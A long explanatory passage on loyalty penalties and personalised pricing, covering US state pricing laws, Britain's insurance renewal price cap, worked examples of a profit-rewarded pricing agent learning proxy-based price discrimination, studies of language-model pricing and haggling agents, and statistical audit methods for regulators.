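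The main limit on Maryland's exemption for retention discounts is that they must be "temporary". A discount that a customer received every week for three years would be hard to defend under that exemption. But the act has other exemptions, including for prices offered as part of a subscription and for customers who agree to share personal data in return for a price. Since loyalty penalties are most common in services that renew, the subscription exemption could matter more than the one for retention discounts. Maryland's lawmakers also dropped wording that would have covered higher prices for groups of customers, so a seller might argue that it could charge more to everyone who had been a member for over three years.

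In Connecticut the discount also looks legal. The retail ban excludes offers to retain customers or attract new ones, so it permits both a personal retention discount and an ordinary introductory discount. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier version of the law required the seller to post the discount, the discounted price and the terms prominently. That would help a loyal customer notice the lower price. But the exemption for retention offers did not require uniform terms, unlike the separate exemption for discounts open to the public, so the seller could apparently still choose who received the offer.

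General consumer law might still apply in an extreme case. If nearly everyone received the discount, the $120 standard price could be fictitious, and advertising a discount from it could be deceptive. The loyalty penalty would be legally safer if many customers paid $120.

New Jersey's law would probably prohibit the retention discount, because the discount depends on a prediction that a particular customer is about to leave. The law allows a discount only if its conditions are public and the seller offers it uniformly to a broad group, or if customers get it by joining a loyalty programme with uniform terms. "10% off for all new customers" might qualify, even though existing customers would pay more for the same groceries. The law is therefore stricter about personal discounts than about simple loyalty penalties.

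### Restricting the data or the price

Most of these laws restrict the information a seller may use. They therefore cover different practices from the British insurance ban, which caps each renewal price at the equivalent new business price.

| Practice | New Jersey's law, for groceries | Britain's rule, for home and motor insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a renewing customer's price because a model predicts they will stay | Forbidden | Forbidden if it takes the price above the cap |
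| Giving all new customers the same advertised discount | Probably allowed | Forbidden if existing customers cannot get the same price |
| Charging more to anyone whose data suggest they rarely compare prices, whether new or existing | Forbidden | Allowed if the policy offers fair value |
| Showing shoppers different prices at random | Probably allowed | Allowed if no renewal price exceeds the cap |

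If Instacart's account is right, it sorted shoppers without using personal data, so its trials would probably have been legal under the American bans. The random trials and the introductory discounts show that a seller can charge people different prices for the same thing without breaking a rule on the use of personal data.

A data rule covers many kinds of discrimination, whether or not they depend on tenure. It can also protect people in markets with no comparison price, such as ride-hailing, where two journeys are rarely identical. It also addresses privacy, since many shoppers object to a company studying their lives to decide what to charge them.

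The economic case for banning personalised prices is less certain. The FTC cites research suggesting that they raise profits and help some customers while harming others. Rival firms can also use personal data to offer lower prices. Maryland tries to keep this benefit by forbidding only increases, but this lets a seller raise the standard price and then discount it for selected customers. New Jersey largely avoids the problem by restricting price changes in both directions, which also prevents some discounts that customers would have liked.

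Data rules are also harder to enforce from outside. If long-standing customers consistently pay more in a matched test, that is good evidence of a loyalty penalty, but the seller may have based the price on something other than personal data. An investigator would need the inputs to the pricing system to find out. Under a price rule, the investigator can start by comparing the two prices, and the seller's reasons matter much less. In insurance, though, the investigator still needs the firm's records, because the firm calculates the cap itself.

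## How a pricing agent could learn a loyalty penalty

A pricing agent rewarded for profit can learn a loyalty penalty without data on how long customers have stayed, if something else in its data predicts which customers are unlikely to leave. American laws that restrict the use of personal data are based on the assumption that a seller needs the restricted data to charge some people more, which may not be true of such an agent.

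### Learning prices from who renews

Suppose a subscription costs £100 a year to provide and the agent can quote £120 or £150 at renewal. Active customers compare prices and rarely accept £150. Inert customers usually renew at either price.

| Customer | Quote | Chance of renewal | Margin if they renew | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | £120 | 70% | £20 | £14.00 |
| Active | £150 | 10% | £50 | £5.00 |
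| Inert | £120 | 95% | £20 | £19.00 |
| Inert | £150 | 85% | £50 | £42.50 |

An agent that learns by trial and error starts without these figures. As its average earnings from each kind of quote settle near the values in the last column, it increasingly quotes £120 to active customers and £150 to inert ones, even if nobody has written a rule about loyalty. The differences are large enough that a few dozen quotes for each combination would usually reveal them.

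If half of the customers are inert and the agent must quote everyone the same price, it will choose £150, which earns an average of £23.75 per customer, compared with £16.50 at £120. Quoting the two groups separate prices earns an average of £28.25. Active customers are then better off than under the best single price, and inert customers pay the same.

These sums count only one renewal, but the agent would still quote an inert customer £150 first if its reward counted profit over five. A customer who accepts that quote will bring in about £135 more, on average, over the other four renewals. Quoting £120 first would raise the chance of keeping the customer by 10 percentage points, which is worth about £13.50, but it would lower the expected profit on the first renewal by £23.50. The reward would have to count twelve renewals at full value before £120 became the better first quote.

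### When a high renewal price is a loyalty penalty

The £150 price is a loyalty penalty if the agent would charge the same person less as a new customer. It probably would, because many new customers have just been comparing offers. If the agent learns that few of them accept £150 and quotes every new customer £120, an inert customer pays £120 in the first year and £150 in each later year, including a £30 penalty.

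If the agent could recognise inert customers before they joined, it might quote them £150 from the start. Nobody would then pay more for having stayed, but the average price would still rise with tenure because active customers leave sooner. The same effect helps explain why British insurance margins still rise with tenure. The table starts with 100 customers of each kind.

| Renewals so far | Active customers left | Inert customers left | Inert share | Average price quoted |
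|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | £135.00 |
| 1 | 70 | 85 | 55% | £136.50 |
| 3 | 34 | 61 | 64% | £139.20 |
| 5 | 17 | 44 | 73% | £141.80 |

This change in the mix of customers makes tenure a useful predictor for a pricing agent with access to it. After five renewals, nearly three quarters of the remaining customers are inert, so long-standing customers accept high prices more often than new ones, even if staying has not changed anyone's behaviour.

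### Why hiding tenure may not help

Suppose the agent's data show which customers have automatic renewal, but not their tenure or whether they are inert. In this example, half of all customers are inert, and 80% of inert customers and 20% of active ones have automatic renewal. Inert customers therefore make up 80% of those with automatic renewal and 20% of those without it.

| Group | Expected profit at £120 | Expected profit at £150 | Quote the agent learns |
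|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic renewal | £18.00 | £35.00 | £150 |
| No automatic renewal | £15.00 | £12.50 | £120 |

The agent now charges most inert customers £150 without any data on tenure. It also quotes £150 to the active customers who have automatic renewal and loses nine in ten of them, but it still earns more than it would from a single price. Other details could serve the same purpose, such as an old version of the product or a long gap since the customer last visited the website. Staff at some British insurers had already treated automatic renewal as a sign of willingness to pay.

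An agent can practise price walking without sorting customers into groups. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market called Bazaar, in which three simple programs compete with a language model for 24 customers. Each program keeps a separate margin for each customer, starting at $3. It raises that margin by $0.50 to $1.50 after a sale and lowers it by $0.25 to $0.75 after a lost sale. After five purchases in a row, a customer's price is therefore about $5 higher than at first, for a product that costs about $75 to supply. The researchers wrote the rule to make the programs harder to exploit, not to study loyalty. The rule doesn't measure tenure, but a record of repeated purchases contains much of the same information.

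Hiding a personal detail from a model can narrow or widen price gaps between users, depending on what data remains. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as personal assistants that recommended flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes to invented users with identical requests but different backgrounds. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Blocking employment data widened GPT-5.5's gap in monthly insurance costs between richer and poorer users from $122 to $171, but blocking financial data nearly eliminated the gap in flight prices.

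These assistants worked for the buyer and chose from a list of fixed prices, so the study is only indirect evidence about sellers. It suggests that hiding tenure would help if tenure were the agent's best clue and nothing else could replace it, but a company that has served someone for years usually has many other clues.

### Prices learned in simulated markets

Before language models set prices, researchers were testing whether algorithms could exploit loyal customers. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (van de Geer, den Boer and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest between eight pricing algorithms in 5,000 simulated markets. Each algorithm could see its rivals' prices and its own sales, but its designers did not know what kinds of customer were in the market. Loyal customers bought from only one seller, chosen at random, and were on average willing to pay 1.5 to 2 times as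 much as shoppers, who always chose the lowest price.

When all eight algorithms competed at once, five charged more on average in markets with a larger share of loyal customers. One of the five mostly copied the lowest price from the previous period, so it probably charged more because its rivals did. The other four adjusted to a group of customers that nobody had described to them. However, each algorithm charged everyone the same price at any one time, so loyal customers never paid more than others buying from the same seller at that time.

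*Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via reinforcement learning* (2023) also applies trial-and-error learning to insurance prices. Its numerical experiments cover quotes for people comparing offers, not renewals.

The language models in Bazaar set a separate price for each customer. They saw only their own costs and the winner, product and price of each earlier sale. After each sale, the model wrote a note on what it had learned about that customer and used the note when setting the next price. Profit depended more on the margin per sale than on the number of sales. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned $2,976, less than a third of what a seller with full knowledge could have made.

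A simple trial-and-error program earned $1,426, more than several of the language models, so a seller would not need an advanced model to learn a different price for each customer. But Bazaar's customers always chose the best offer, so the models could profit from learning what customers valued, but not from their reluctance to leave.

### A field experiment with real buyers

The strongest evidence that a seller can learn to charge real buyers different prices comes from ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service that charges businesses a monthly fee. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) describes two experiments from 2015. In the first, the company quoted each of 7,866 businesses one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. The share that bought fell from 36% at the lowest price to 11% at the highest.

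Dubé and Misra then estimated how each business's answers to the registration questions affected its response to price. Their model was

chance of buying = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × price))),

where a and b depend on the answers, such as the state, the type of job and the benefits on offer. A value of b further below zero means that the business is more sensitive to price. For each business, the researchers looked for the price that maximised expected revenue, allowing for uncertainty in a and b. The results ranged from $126 to $6,292, and the model predicted 19% more revenue than from the best single price of $327. ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to charge more than $499, and with that limit the predicted gain fell to 8%.

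The second experiment tested the prices on new prospects.

| | $99 for everyone | $249 for everyone | Personalised, up to $499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1,360 | 1,430 | 2,485 |
| Share that bought | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Revenue per business | $22.57 | $37.79 | $41.59 |

Personalised prices brought in 10% more than a single price of $249. The difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.069), but it is close to the model's prediction. Most of the improvement over the old $99 price came from charging everyone more, and the company later adopted $249 as its standard price.

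With no upper limit, 63% of businesses would have paid less under personalised pricing than under the best single price. But the total benefit to buyers, meaning what they were willing to pay minus what they paid, would have fallen by 25%, because a minority would have paid much more. The $499 limit reduced that loss to 2%. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, published by Microeconomic Insights, estimates a similar pattern in ride-hailing, where 62.5% of riders gain from personalised prices but riders as a whole lose 2–3%.

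Dubé and Misra also simulated laws that ban the use of some types of data. They sorted the registration answers into six groups and recalculated the prices for 62 combinations of permitted groups. The seller could not base prices directly on a banned answer, but it could estimate that answer from the permitted ones. Under every combination, the seller earned more than it would have by charging a single price. Some of the bans left buyers worse off in total than if the seller had used all the data.

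The experiments included only businesses that had never paid for the service, so they cannot show a loyalty penalty. But they show that a few ordinary questions can reveal differences in willingness to pay large enough to make charging different prices worthwhile. An insurer or broadband company has much more information about a renewing customer.

Customers may punish a seller when they discover that others paid less. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester on people who had recently bought an item that the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the effect was largest among the most valuable customers. A pricing agent could learn from such losses to limit the loyalty penalty, but only if its reward covers a long enough period to include them. The inert customers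 in the worked example are also the least likely to see what newcomers pay.

### Haggling as personalised pricing

A language model that haggles can personalise a price without first estimating the most a buyer would pay. It can start with a high price and lower it in steps, so a buyer who accepts early pays more than one who holds out. For this reason, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) treats bargaining as price discrimination.

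They had five language models from 2025 negotiate with each other 15,000 times. The seller had a secret minimum price and the buyer a secret maximum. If a deal was possible, the seller's share of the available gain was

(price − seller's minimum) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum).

OpenAI's o3 was the most successful seller. It opened at about three times its minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made concessions to close the deal, and captured 77% of the available gain on average, compared with 50% for DeepSeek-V3. If the seller's minimum is £100 and the buyer's maximum is £200, those shares give prices of £177 and £150.

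Choosing a weak model cost buyers money too. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly, kept only 24% of the gain, and closed the fewest deals of any buyer. Against o3, it kept less than 12%, which means a price of about £188 in the same example. These models are out of date, but a patient seller can profit from a hasty buyer whichever models they use.

Buyers with more money to spend also did worse. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buyer agents different budgets for the same cars, electronics and homes. They told every agent to get the lowest price it could and to reveal its budget only if necessary. Agents with high budgets still settled sooner and got smaller discounts. The seller could therefore end up charging people more if they could afford it, even without having their financial data.

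The instructions a firm gives its agent can matter more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between nine models. They told the agents how much each side would lose by waiting, and these settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. A retailer could tell its agent to be patient, while a customer whose insurance runs out tomorrow has little time to bargain.

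Firms can also train an agent to bargain harder. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a negotiation in which a buyer agent, trained through trial and error, opened very low and raised its offer in small steps. Its budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. It paid $30, keeping about 79% of the possible gain. This is a single example from the buyer's side, but a seller could use the same method.

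The choice of reward affects what the agent learns. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small models on examples of good bargaining, which roughly doubled their share of the gain but led to fewer deals. Trial-and-error training then restored the number of deals but lost some of the increase in their share. The models did not learn from the reward to tell which deals were worth accepting.

These negotiations show that a selling agent can get different prices from different buyers, and that buyers who concede quickly pay more. None of the negotiations involved a customer renewing, but if customers who rarely switch also haggle less, as seems likely, the same process would produce a loyalty penalty.

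### What a shopping assistant's questions give away

A buyer might hope to avoid these problems by sending an AI assistant to shop and telling it nothing about money. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether the assistant's side of the conversation would still reveal the buyer's willingness to pay. The study simulated 720 shopping trips for wireless headphones, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, playing every role.

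In half of the trials, the buyer agent received a description of a person but no budget. The researchers wrote six descriptions and assigned each a target willingness to pay, from $50 for a graduate student with very little money to $500 for a serious audiophile. In the other half, the agent received no description, only one of the same six amounts as a budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. Each combination had 60 trials.

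The buyer agent and a seller agent talked for up to four turns each. The seller had five models of headphones priced from $49.99 to $399.99 and could offer a discount of up to 10%. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. It wasn't given a price list, but the seller usually mentioned prices in the conversation.

| Target | Person in the description | Average estimate with a description | Average estimate with a secret budget |
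|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Graduate student | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | Recent graduate in a first job | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | Young marketing professional | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | Consultant who often travels | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | Music enthusiast | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | Serious audiophile | $510 | $222 |

To summarise these results, Alavi and Nozari fitted the line

estimate = α + β × target.

A slope β of 1 means the estimate rises by a dollar for every dollar added to the target, and a slope of 0 means the conversation reveals nothing about the target. The slope was 1.00 with a description (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.05) and 0.21 with a secret budget (0.17 to 0.26). Individual estimates were much less precise than the averages. Even with a description, only 58% of them fell within 25% of the target, compared with 36% for secret budgets.

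The descriptions included phrases such as "every dollar matters", so the assistant might have just repeated them. Alavi and Nozari rewrote the descriptions without any words about money, and the slope fell to 0.85. In a separate test, they kept the original descriptions but removed personal details, such as jobs and hobbies, from the finished conversations, and the slope was 0.93. The agent reading these conversations could still see which features the buyer asked about and how the buyer reacted to prices. The student's assistant questioned whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's asked technical questions and did not object to the most expensive pair.

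The wording of the original descriptions was not the cause either. The overall slope was still 1.00 with two more descriptions for each target, a second version of the instructions and 450 extra trials. But the choice of person made a big difference at some levels. The three descriptions meant to represent a $300 buyer produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480.

When the researchers removed all dollar amounts from the conversations, the estimates for the six original buyers were still in the right order but far too high. The average estimate for the audiophile was $1,390. A real seller would know its own prices, so it would not have this problem.

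This is good evidence that an assistant's questions reflect the person it represents, but weaker evidence that a seller could discover what a real person would pay. The researchers chose the targets themselves and never measured anyone's willingness to pay, so the slope of 1.00 means the model's guesses agreed with the researchers' labels. Using the same model as both buyer and reader may have made the conversations easier to interpret. The seller agent also had to answer honestly and avoid pushing expensive products, so nobody paid a personalised price.

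Alavi and Nozari conclude that instructions to the assistant cannot prevent the leak. Their experiment does not establish this, because they edited the conversations afterwards and never told an assistant with a description to hide its preferences. They suggest using a go-between to turn the description into a generic request, changing the description between shopping trips, or pooling many buyers so that the seller cannot link a conversation to a person. All three would make the assistant less useful. An assistant given only a secret budget hid much more in this experiment, but it had no information about what the buyer needed.

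A buyer's assistant could also enforce a firm price limit. In Xie's theoretical model, the seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share η of the product's value, and the buyer's agent insists on a share σ. The two agents estimate the value separately, at S and B, so a deal is possible only if

(1 − η) × S ≤ (1 − σ) × B.

If both shares are 20%, and the seller's agent estimates the value at £200 while the buyer's agent estimates it at £170, the seller asks £160 but the buyer will pay at most £136. The limit protects the buyer from an inflated price but also prevents the sale.

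To charge a loyalty penalty, a seller needs to know whether the customer will leave, which may be easier to infer than exactly how much the customer would pay. An assistant that asks only how to renew and never mentions a rival's price may immediately reveal that the customer is likely to stay. Alavi and Nozari did not test renewals, so how well this would work is unknown.

### What companies have deployed

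Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and none of the studies combines real buyers, individual prices and existing customers.

| Study | Real buyers? | A separate price for each buyer? | Existing customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| van de Geer and colleagues | No | No | Simulated loyal customers |
| Dubé and Misra | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bergemann and colleagues | No | Yes, through haggling | No |
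| Ahmed and colleagues | No | Yes | Simulated repeat buyers, free to switch |
| Alavi and Nozari | No | No, only an estimate of willingness to pay | No |

Companies already use language models to negotiate real prices, but Liang and Xu's main examples come from procurement, where the agent buys for a large firm. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In consumer markets, FishBargain haggles on behalf of people selling second-hand goods on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace. In an Anthropic demonstration called Project Deal, AI agents traded employees' personal belongings, and the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. These examples show that agents can affect what people pay outside a simulation, but none of them involves a company renewing its customers' contracts.

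None of these studies or deployments shows an agent learning a loyalty penalty in the field. The closest documented case is British insurance before 2022, where people chose the goal and built predictions of renewal into the price. An agent that learns by trial and error could reach the same result without anyone at the firm deciding to charge loyal customers more.

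## Running the regulators' audits on a pricing agent

Suppose a motor insurer uses the agent from the last worked example. Each policy has expected claims of £100, and the agent quotes £120 to active customers and £150 to inert ones. The agent has no data on tenure. It identifies inert customers by their choice of automatic renewal, and the insurer also asks new customers on its quote form whether they want automatic renewal. For simplicity, assume that every inert customer chooses it and no active customer does.

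### Margin by tenure

The FCA's 2019 test compared margins, as a share of the price, for customers of different tenure. This agent earns 17% on a £120 policy and 33% on a £150 one. Active customers leave sooner, so the average margin rises with tenure.

| Renewals so far | Share with automatic renewal | Average margin | Margin with automatic renewal | Margin without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
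| 1 | 55% | 25.8% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 64% | 27.4% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 73% | 28.8% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The last two columns are flat, so a regression that includes automatic renewal shows that tenure has no effect and that automatic renewal adds 17 percentage points to the margin. An auditor who looked only at the averages would suspect price walking. With its main 2019 model, which included automatic renewal, the FCA would have cleared this agent of price walking and reported the 17 points separately. If the agent had relied on something missing from the auditor's data, the auditor could not have explained the rise with tenure.

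Whether the auditor should control for the signal depends on the purpose of the test, since both versions give correct results. The test with the control shows that the agent never raises a price because a customer has stayed, while the test without it shows that long-standing customers pay more on average than new customers who cost the same to serve.

### The equivalent new business price

The insurer applies the British price cap by asking the agent to quote each renewing customer as if they were new. A new customer who chooses automatic renewal gets a quote of £150, so the cap for an inert customer is £150 and the agent passes.

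The agent would fail the audit if it relied on a signal that appeared only after people joined. Suppose it recognised inert customers because they had ignored three renewal letters. No new customer has done that, so the agent would quote all new customers £120, and each £150 renewal would be £30 over the cap.

The FCA's rules require firms to include new information about risk, such as driving data, in the equivalent price. An unopened letter doesn't qualify, even though the insurer learned of it during the policy, because it is not evidence of risk. If the insurer counted it anyway, its equivalent prices for long-standing customers would systematically exceed what newcomers pay, which the FCA can use as evidence of discrimination by tenure.

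Varying quotes at random creates another difficulty. If the agent draws the renewal price and the new-customer price separately from the same range, the renewal price will be higher about half the time, even though the agent treats both groups alike. The insurer can avoid this by using one draw for both prices, or by charging the lower of the two.

### What a manager could truthfully sign

Until 2025, a senior manager had to sign a yearly attestation that began "I attest that I am satisfied" (FCA). This insurer's manager could sign some statements about the agent but not others.

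| Statement | Could the manager sign it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not use tenure as an input | Yes | A list of its inputs |
| No renewal price exceeded the equivalent new business price | Yes | Both prices for every renewal notice |
| No customer's margin rose because they stayed | Yes | Records that follow the same customers over time |
| Average margins do not rise with tenure | No | The averages show a rise from 25% to 29% |
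| Our pricing does not discriminate against longer-standing customers | Only if the insurer can justify charging more for automatic renewal | A written justification and an analysis of its effect on prices |

The attestation did not require equal average margins, but the manager had to be satisfied that pricing was consistent with the aims of the rules. One aim is to give customers a realistic picture of the long-term cost, and the insurer has a reasonable case that its pricing does this, because an inert customer sees the £150 price from the start.

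A signed attestation is reliable only if evidence supports it. The FCA's *General insurance pricing attestation multi-firm review* (2022) examined the records that 18 insurers and 48 intermediaries had given their managers before the first attestation. Only 11 of the 66 firms supplied records that met the FCA's expectations. Another 27 described their controls clearly but included no evidence that the controls worked or that their models' prices complied. The remaining 28 supplied too little information to support an attestation.

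The FCA then met the managers who had signed at 15 of the firms and was generally satisfied that better evidence existed elsewhere in the business, so the poor records do not prove that many firms were breaking the rules. But managers had been able to sign without the key evidence to hand. Some had relied mainly on an internal audit report, or on colleagues' signatures with little record of how those colleagues had reached their view.

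This weakness matters more when an agent learns its own prices. Committee minutes and pricing guides record what people decided, and nobody at this insurer decided to charge inert customers £30 more. A manager who had never seen prices broken down by automatic renewal could sign in good faith. A reviewer would need the agent's quotes to find the gap.

Firms must still keep pricing records now that the attestation has ended, including records of the controls that stop a pricing model from setting systematically higher prices the longer a customer stays. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA CP25/37*, the FCA has also proposed deleting a record-retention rule linked to the attestation.

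### A matched test that changes one fact

In a matched test, the auditor asks the agent for two quotes with the same driver, car, address, start date and sales channel. The agent quotes £150 for a customer who chooses automatic renewal and £120 for one who does not. Expected claims are £100 for both, so the whole £30 gap is extra margin.

The result depends on which fact the auditor changes. If both customers have automatic renewal, but one is new and the other has stayed for ten years, both quotes are £150. A test designed to find a loyalty penalty would therefore miss the £30.

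An auditor who doesn't know which signal the agent uses can change each input in turn. With 400 inputs, about as many as in the largest models the FCA found in 2019, a 5% significance level would produce around 20 false alarms even if none of the inputs affected the price. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each input requires stronger evidence.

### Which rule the agent breaks

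The answer depends mostly on when the agent can recognise an inert customer.

| Audit | Agent can see the signal in new customers | Signal appears only after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin by tenure | Rises slowly from 25% to 29% over five renewals | Jumps from 17% to 26% at the first renewal, then rises slowly |
| Margin of an inert customer over time | Stays at 33% | Jumps from 17% to 33% |
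| Renewal price compared with the cap | Passes | £30 too high for every inert customer |
| Matched test of two renewing customers, changing only the signal | £30 gap | £30 gap |

The agent that relies on unopened letters clearly breaks the British price cap. The Irish cap allows a price jump at the first renewal, so the agent would probably pass it if it could recognise inert customers by then.

The agent that relies on automatic renewal complies with the British cap, but it may still break the broader rule against systematic discrimination by tenure. The FCA said in questions and answers for firms, updated in September 2024, that avoiding direct or intentional discrimination is not enough. A firm can also break the rule by using factors highly correlated with tenure, if this leads to systematically higher margins for long-standing customers. This can happen even when tenure makes no difference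 within any single group of customers, as in the last two columns of the first table. The firm must then show that it has "genuine, legitimate grounds" for its approach.

The FCA did not say how high a correlation has to be. If the insurer had recruited 100 customers of each kind every year for a long time, its inert customers would have renewed 5.7 times on average and its active ones 2.3 times, but the correlation between automatic renewal and tenure would be only about 0.29. However, the FCA also treats consistently higher margins among long-standing customers as an important sign of discrimination, and this agent would produce them.

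Other FCA statements favour the insurer. When asked whether a firm may charge a lower margin to new customers it expects to leave soon, as this agent does, the FCA replied that firms may use their commercial judgement to set new-customer margins, within the rules on renewal prices, tenure and fair value. In the FCA's evaluation a year later, Chan and colleagues accepted that the customer mix can make average margins rise with tenure.

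The insurer would therefore probably escape action for discrimination by tenure, though the 2024 guidance allows the FCA to ask for a justification. It would be awkward for the insurer to answer that these customers are less likely to leave, since the FCA introduced the rules to stop firms from exploiting that. The FCA's two examples of acceptable changes in the customer mix don't rely on this justification. In one, a firm changes its margin for all new customers between periods. In the other, it earns different margins through different sales channels, for instance because some cost more to run.

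The fair value rules are another possible obstacle. Under these rules, a firm should not charge a margin that isn't reasonably related to its costs or to the quality of the cover and service. The extra £30 doesn't reflect any added cost or any better cover or service. But the FCA applies this test to a product as a whole, not to each contract, so the insurer could point to its average new-customer price of £135.

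A ban on tenure pricing protects inert customers only if this agent cannot identify them until after they join. The insurer must then charge them the same as newcomers. If the agent can identify them at the start, it can comply by raising their first quote. An inert customer who would have paid £120 in the first year and £150 in each of the next four, £720 in all, now pays £750. There is no loyalty penalty by the definition used in these cases, because a new customer with the same details pays the same. But the inert customer pays £30 more over the five years than without the ban, and still pays £30 a year more than an active customer who costs the same to insure.

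This happens only if the customer accepts £150 at the outset. Some customers would compare offers and go elsewhere, which is how the ban is supposed to help.

### How many quotes an auditor needs

A single pair of quotes is enough if the agent always gives the same answer to the same request. But agents that learn by trial and error vary their prices to test their effects, and a language model may answer the same request differently each time. The auditor then has to compare averages over many quotes.

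Suppose the quotes have a standard deviation *s* and the auditor wants to detect a true gap of *d*. The number of quotes needed in each group is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / *d*)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an agent with no gap will fail the test one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test will detect a true gap of *d* four times out of five. With a standard deviation of £20 and a gap of £5,

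*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 16 ≈ 251.

The auditor needs about 251 quotes with automatic renewal and 251 without it. The rule of thumb for the grocery tests, which gave the smallest gap that chance would rarely exceed, suggests only 128 in each group, but a test of that size would miss a true £5 gap about half the time.

| True gap | Standard deviation £10 | Standard deviation £20 | Standard deviation £40 |
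|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 16 | 63 | 251 |
| £5 | 63 | 251 | 1,004 |
| £2 | 392 | 1,568 | 6,272 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many quotes. The £30 gap in the example would take fewer than ten quotes in each group to detect, at a standard deviation of £20. Testing 400 inputs for a £5 gap at the stricter significance level would take about 700 quotes in each group for each input.

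Real customers' prices vary much more because the customers differ. Chan and colleagues report a standard deviation of £576 for new motor customers' prices after the ban. With that much variation, a simple comparison of average prices would require about 208,000 customers in each group to detect a £5 gap. The FCA had millions of records and could reduce the variation by adjusting for expected claims and other details, but an auditor who can hold everything else constant needs far less data.

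### What is easier with software than with staff

Testing call-centre staff is slow and imprecise. If each call took ten minutes, 502 calls would take about 84 hours. The testers would also speak to many different employees, some of whom might be more generous than others or might recognise a caller from the day before.

An auditor with a copy of a pricing agent can send it the same request hundreds of times, changing only one fact. The auditor should freeze the copy so that it doesn't learn from the test, and clear its memory between requests. If the agent haggles, the auditor can send the same messages in each conversation and change one sentence, such as a mention of a rival's cheaper quote.

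With a copy of the agent and access to its inputs, an auditor can also enter any tenure and renewal history, whereas test shoppers cannot fake a long history with an insurer. Normally, only the firm or a regulator with the power to demand access could run this test.

The auditor may also be able to remove much of the random variation. Software usually generates random prices from a starting number called a seed. If both requests in a pair use the same seed, their random variations tend to match and largely cancel out in the difference between the quotes. When the two quotes in each pair have a correlation of 0.9, the auditor needs about 25 pairs instead of 251 quotes in each group.

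Firms can also log every quote with the inputs, the date, the seed and the version of the agent that produced it. The FCA asked some insurers to rerun old models for its market study, and a complete log would spare firms from doing this. If the agent keeps learning, the firm would also need to save copies of it, because the cap applies on the day the firm prepares the renewal notice and the agent may quote differently a month later.

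### Requiring the same spread of prices

A stricter test would compare all the prices that two groups face. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, call a seller's pricing non-discriminatory if customers who cost the same to serve face the same distribution of prices, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, for every cost *c* and every set of prices *M*,

P(price in *M* | cost *c*, group 1) = P(price in *M* | cost *c*, group 2).

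If 30% of the men who cost £100 to insure get quotes above £140, then 30% of the women who cost £100 to insure must too. The seller's pricing method doesn't matter, so the seller cannot pass the audit by hiding customers' sex from the agent and using something correlated with sex instead.

The example agent fails this test when the groups are new and long-standing customers, because it quotes £150 to 50% of newcomers and 73% of those with five renewals. To pass, it could quote £120 to about a third of the inert long-standing customers. Long-standing customers would then do as well as newcomers overall, but the other inert customers would still pay £150. If the groups were customers with and without automatic renewal, the agent could no longer use that signal to charge one group more.

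A regulator could require the test for groups that there is good reason to protect, as long as someone knows who belongs to them.

| Groups compared | Could a regulator require equal price distributions? |
|---|---|
| Race or sex | Yes in principle, but many sellers do not record race |
| New and long-standing customers | Yes, because the firm knows each customer's tenure |
| With and without automatic renewal | Yes, but customers can change groups by changing a setting |
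| Vulnerable and other customers | Only with better records than British broadband firms had |
| Inert and active customers | Hard to enforce directly, because inertia is only a prediction |

Strack and Yang are concerned with protected characteristics such as race and sex. They cite the example of American lending law, which requires lenders to offer the same interest rates to black and white borrowers with the same expected cost of default. The US consumer finance regulator investigated Wells Fargo over differences in how often it gave female and black applicants discounts of 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points.

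Applying the equal-distribution test to tenure would be stricter than the FCA's 2024 guidance, which lets a firm justify higher margins for long-standing customers. Under the test, only a difference in cost could justify a difference in price. The regulator would have to include the costs of service and of each sales channel as well as expected claims, or the test would forbid price differences that have nothing to do with willingness to pay.

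The test may not benefit even the protected group. Strack and Yang study a monopolist that knows exactly what each customer would pay. It can satisfy the test by pairing customers from the two groups and setting one price for each pair. Suppose each customer costs £100 to serve, and one would pay up to £125 and the other up to £160. Selling to both at £125 earns £50, but selling only to the second at £160 earns £60, so the firm doesn't sell to the first. If the first would pay £135, selling to both at that price earns £70, and the second saves £25. Which group benefits more depends on the market, and some customers with a low willingness to pay lose access. Competition would limit these effects, but a firm with many customers who rarely switch has some of a monopolist's power.

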